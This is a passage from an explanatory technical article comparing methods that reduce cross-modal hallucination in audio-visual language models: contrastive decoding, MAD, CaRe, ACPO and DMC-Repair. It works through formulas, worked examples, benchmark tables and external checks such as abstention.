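Here it is 4/7, or 0.57, but it should be zero because the question is only about sound. Ma and Lin measured 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.55 for MiniCPM-o 2.6, so the picture influenced answers about sound roughly as much as the sound did.

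In *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs*, Mi, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead took yes-or-no questions that a model had answered wrongly when given both inputs, and removed the misleading input. The model then answered 53–74% of these questions correctly on CMM and 32–46% on AVHBench, the two benchmarks of misleading sounds and pictures.

These figures overstate how reliable the single input is, because any change to a wrong yes-or-no answer makes it right. A fair test also counts the right answers that become wrong when an input is removed. On AVHBench, when a model's answer with one input differed from its answer with both, the single-input answer was right in only 49–60% of cases. In some of the tests, removing the misleading input therefore spoiled about as many answers as it corrected.

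### Contrastive decoding

The right repair depends on where the fault lies. Balancing the training data weakens learned associations, and closing the modality gap mainly helps mixed search, but neither targets evidence that a model receives and doesn't use. Contrastive decoding does, and it requires no training. The system runs the model once with the picture and once with a degraded copy, then favours words whose scores depend on the picture:

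new score(w) = score(w | picture) + α × [score(w | picture) − score(w | degraded picture)]

Here w is a candidate for the next word, its score is the number that the model converts into a probability, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a photograph shows a kite on a beach but no parasol, and the model has written "In the background there is a". With α = 1, the scores might be:

| Next word | With the picture | With a blurred picture | New score |
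| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| kite | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| parasol | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

If "kite" and "parasol" were the only two candidates, the correction would raise the probability of "kite" from 45% to 77%. It adds little to the score for "parasol" because the model rates a parasol as likely on a beach even when the picture is blurred.

But if the blur also hid the beach, the score for "parasol" might fall to 0.2. Its new score would be 4.2, so the correction would strengthen the error. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method helps only if degrading the picture lowers the right word's score more than the wrong word's.

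There is good evidence that this condition often fails. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of the method, measuring how strongly each pushed against a model's "yes" when the model wrongly said that an object was present and when it was right. Visual contrastive decoding, which adds noise to the picture, pushed harder against the false "yes" than against the correct one in 52.3% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The other two versions did so in 63.9% and 69.1%.

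In captions, most of the improvement came from a secondary rule that discards unlikely words before the system picks one. This rule brings the output close to that of greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size, the captions scored as well or better.

A repair can also raise a benchmark score merely by changing how often the model answers "yes". *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) reports that biasing a model towards "yes" gave results similar to contrastive decoding. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, visual contrastive decoding raised the share of "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.6% for objects that were present, but also from 8.1% to 10.4% for absent ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A version called AvisC, which alters the image vectors instead of the picture, raised the share to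 76.0% for present objects and lowered it to 7.0% for absent ones. Contrastive decoding can therefore work, but much depends on how the system degrades the input.

### Modality-Adaptive Decoding and CaRe

For video with sound, the system also has to decide which input to contrast. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MAD*, let the model choose. Their method, Modality-Adaptive Decoding (MAD), first asks the model whether the question needs audio, video or both. It converts the scores of these three words into weights that add up to one, and uses them to set the strength of each contrast:

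α(modality) = γ × weight(modality)

The researchers set γ to 2.5. For "What sound is heard?", the weights might be 0.8 for audio, 0.1 for video and 0.1 for both. Multiplying by γ would give the contrast for audio alone a strength of 2.0 and the contrast for video alone a strength of 0.25. To compute the contrasts, MAD runs the model on the full clip, the clip without its picture, the clip without its sound, and the question alone.

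Adaptive weights account for only part of the gain. On CMM, Video-LLaMA2's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 79.4% with three equal weights and to 81.3% with adaptive ones.

CaRe, the method of Mi and colleagues, intervenes only when it finds a conflict. It asks the model which modality the question needs, runs the model without the other one, and compares the answer with the original. If the two conflict, CaRe runs the full clip again. In the last three layers, it moves the vector at the end of the prompt towards the matching vector from the single-input run:

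new vector = v(both) + a × [v(single) − v(both)]

At a = 0 the original vector is unchanged, and at a = 1 the single-input vector would replace it. For Qwen2.5-Omni, a lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and increases with the confidence of the single-input answer.

Both papers tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni on the same tasks, and Mi and colleagues also reran MAD with its published code. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after each repair.

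| Task | MAD, original test | MAD, rerun | CaRe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMM, misleading picture | 64.5 → 76.8 | 69.3 → 69.5 | 69.3 → 82.0 |
| CMM, misleading sound | 72.3 → 84.3 | 71.8 → 75.5 | 71.8 → 89.8 |
| AVHBench, questions about sounds | 73.0 → 78.7 | 67.6 → 79.0 | 67.6 → 80.9 |
| AVHBench, questions about visible things | 80.7 → 84.4 | 74.1 → 85.0 | 74.1 → 85.1 |

CaRe has the highest accuracy in every row, but on AVHBench it beats the rerun of MAD by less than two points. MAD's own results differ by much more between the original test and the rerun. On CMM, it gained about 12 points in the original test and 2 in the rerun, while on AVHBench it gained more in the rerun. The unmodified model's scores also differ by up to 6.6 points between the papers, so differences in prompts or processing can evidently affect scores as much as some of the repairs do.

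CaRe's AVHBench gains also don't fit another result in the same paper. When the two runs conflicted on questions about sounds, CaRe was right 63.1% of the time, and the original answers must have been right 45.8% of the time. That 17-point improvement could raise overall accuracy by 13.3 points only if 77% of the questions caused a conflict. But the unmodified model could then have scored at most 58%, and its reported score is 67.6%. The CMM results don't have this problem, because 167 of 800 questions caused a conflict and CaRe raised the number of right answers by about 123.

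CaRe and MAD both take extra time. In tests by Mi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni took about 4.4 seconds per question on its own, 6.7 with CaRe and 16.6 with MAD. CaRe also needs a fixed set of possible answers to compare, so it can't yet correct a free-form description.

### Training on mismatched pictures and sounds

Training can change how the model uses its inputs, so the system doesn't need extra runs for each answer. Audio-Contrastive Preference Optimization (ACPO), the method of Baid and colleagues, teaches a model to prefer one response to another. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the standard loss is:

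L = −log σ( β × [ log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the original model, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model in training gives y⁺ a higher probability relative to y⁻ than the original model did.

If picture and sound always match, a model can learn to produce the preferred response from the picture alone. ACPO therefore swaps soundtracks between clips. If a video of cows is paired with the sound of a man speaking, the preferred answer to "Describe what you hear" describes the speech, and the rejected one describes the cows. Other pairs keep the caption but change the sound, so the model learns to assign a caption a lower probability when the soundtrack no longer supports it.

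Both the swapped clips and the comparison between responses matter. When Baid and colleagues trained Video-LLaMA2 to caption swapped clips without using rejected responses, its accuracy on AVHBench stayed at 74.0% for questions about sounds but fell from 77.2% to 64.3% for questions about visible things. With ACPO, these scores rose to 79.9% and 77.7%.

Ma and Lin's method, DMC-Repair, trains the model on the same four combinations as their diagnostic. The correct answer is always the one supported by the input the question asks about, sound or picture, whatever the other input contains. Neither the irrelevant input nor a mismatch between the two predicts the answer, so the model has to use the question to select the right input.

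On held-out questions about sound, the Shortcut Index fell from 0.559 to 0.224. When picture and sound conflicted, the share of answers that followed the sound rose by 13.7 points. By contrast, three reinforcement-learning rewards for describing the inputs well increased the picture's influence on answers about sound.

ACPO and DMC-Repair both raised accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sounds, but they corrected different errors. Half of these questions are about sounds that are present, so one can calculate the accuracy on absent sounds from the published figures.

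| Model | Present sounds confirmed (%) | Absent sounds rejected (%) | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video-LLaMA2 | 88.5 | 59.5 | 74.0 |
| With ACPO | 82.8 | 77.0 | 79.9 |
| Ma and Lin's version of Qwen2.5-Omni | 49.1 | 74.7 | 61.9 |
| With DMC-Repair | 61.7 | 73.7 | 67.7 |
| With DMC-Repair, then reinforcement learning | 75.4 | 71.0 | 73.2 |

ACPO made the model report far fewer sounds that weren't there, but it missed a few more real ones. DMC-Repair improved results by helping the model detect sounds it had previously missed, though false reports became slightly more common. DMC-Repair therefore helps when a model ignores the soundtrack, but this test gives no evidence that it reduces hallucination in the narrow sense of unsupported claims.

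### Do the gains carry over?

DMC-Repair has the best evidence of transfer to new data. Ma and Lin settled on the model and the criteria for success before they used their main test set. They then tested the model on AVQA, a collection of everyday videos not used in its training. The picture's influence on answers about sound fell by 62%. When picture and sound conflicted, the share of answers that followed the sound rose by 18 percentage points.

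Evidence for the two decoding methods is weaker. Chung and colleagues chose γ using 100 examples from each benchmark, and Mi and colleagues used different CaRe settings on CMM and AVHBench for one of their models. The benchmarks also make it unusually easy to choose the right input, because their questions ask what the model can see or hear, whereas a question such as "Is the baby upset?" doesn't indicate which input to use. CaRe's text-only check agreed with the benchmarks' intended modality in at least 99.5% of cases.

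None of the four repairs did much harm on ordinary inputs, as far as the papers tested this.

| Repair | Ordinary test | Before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAD | Music questions with picture and sound, accuracy | 78.1 → 79.1 |
| CaRe | Everyday video questions, accuracy | 61.5 → 61.8 |
| ACPO | Captions of visible content, METEOR | 22.7 → 20.4 |
| DMC-Repair | Questions about visible content, accuracy | 83.3 → 80.6 |

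METEOR measures agreement with a reference caption. The loss for DMC-Repair could be due to chance, because the test had only 27 groups of questions. ACPO also slightly weakened Video-LLaMA2's resistance to misleading sounds.

A developer can reasonably expect these repairs to help similar open models somewhat, but not by the published number of percentage points. Ma and Lin list six papers that tested models built on Qwen2.5-Omni with AVHBench's questions about sounds. Before any repair, the models' accuracy ranged from 61.9% to 77.4%. All four repairs also require access to the model's scores, vectors or weights, so most users of commercial systems can't apply them.

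### Checks around the model

Users and developers can also add checks outside the model. Before passing a question to the model, software can confirm that the photograph arrived, that it opens, and that the encoder produced vectors from it. The model's answer can't replace this check, because it may be a mirage. A text label that mentions an attachment can make mirages more likely. Software can't easily tell whether an X-ray belongs to the right patient, but showing the image beside the answer gives the user a chance to notice a mismatch.

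The evidence for keeping the source beside the output is indirect. For example, transcriptionists removed a large share of dictation errors. The experiments with radiologists show that people who have access to the source don't always use it well.

Asking a model for the region or timestamp that supports a claim makes the source quicker to check. Moondream's success at locating the legs of the altered animals suggests that it may also improve the answer. But a model can also invent a location, as Gemini 3 Pro did for the missing brain scan. The system can test a location by covering that part of the picture, or silencing those seconds of sound, and asking again. If the model still reports a fifth leg after the leg is hidden, its answer probably didn't depend on that region.

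Abstaining helps if the questions the system declines are mostly ones it would get wrong. OpenAI's results with GPT-5 suggest that training can encourage this, if the prompt allows the model to report a problem.

Suppose the valve system declines 300 of 1,000 photographs, including 200 that it would have got wrong. Its error rate falls from 38% on all 1,000 to 26% on the 700 it still judges, but an inspector now has to check 300 valves, 100 of which the system would have judged correctly. The company needs both the error rate and the number of declined photographs to decide whether this is worthwhile, because a system that declines every photograph makes no errors.
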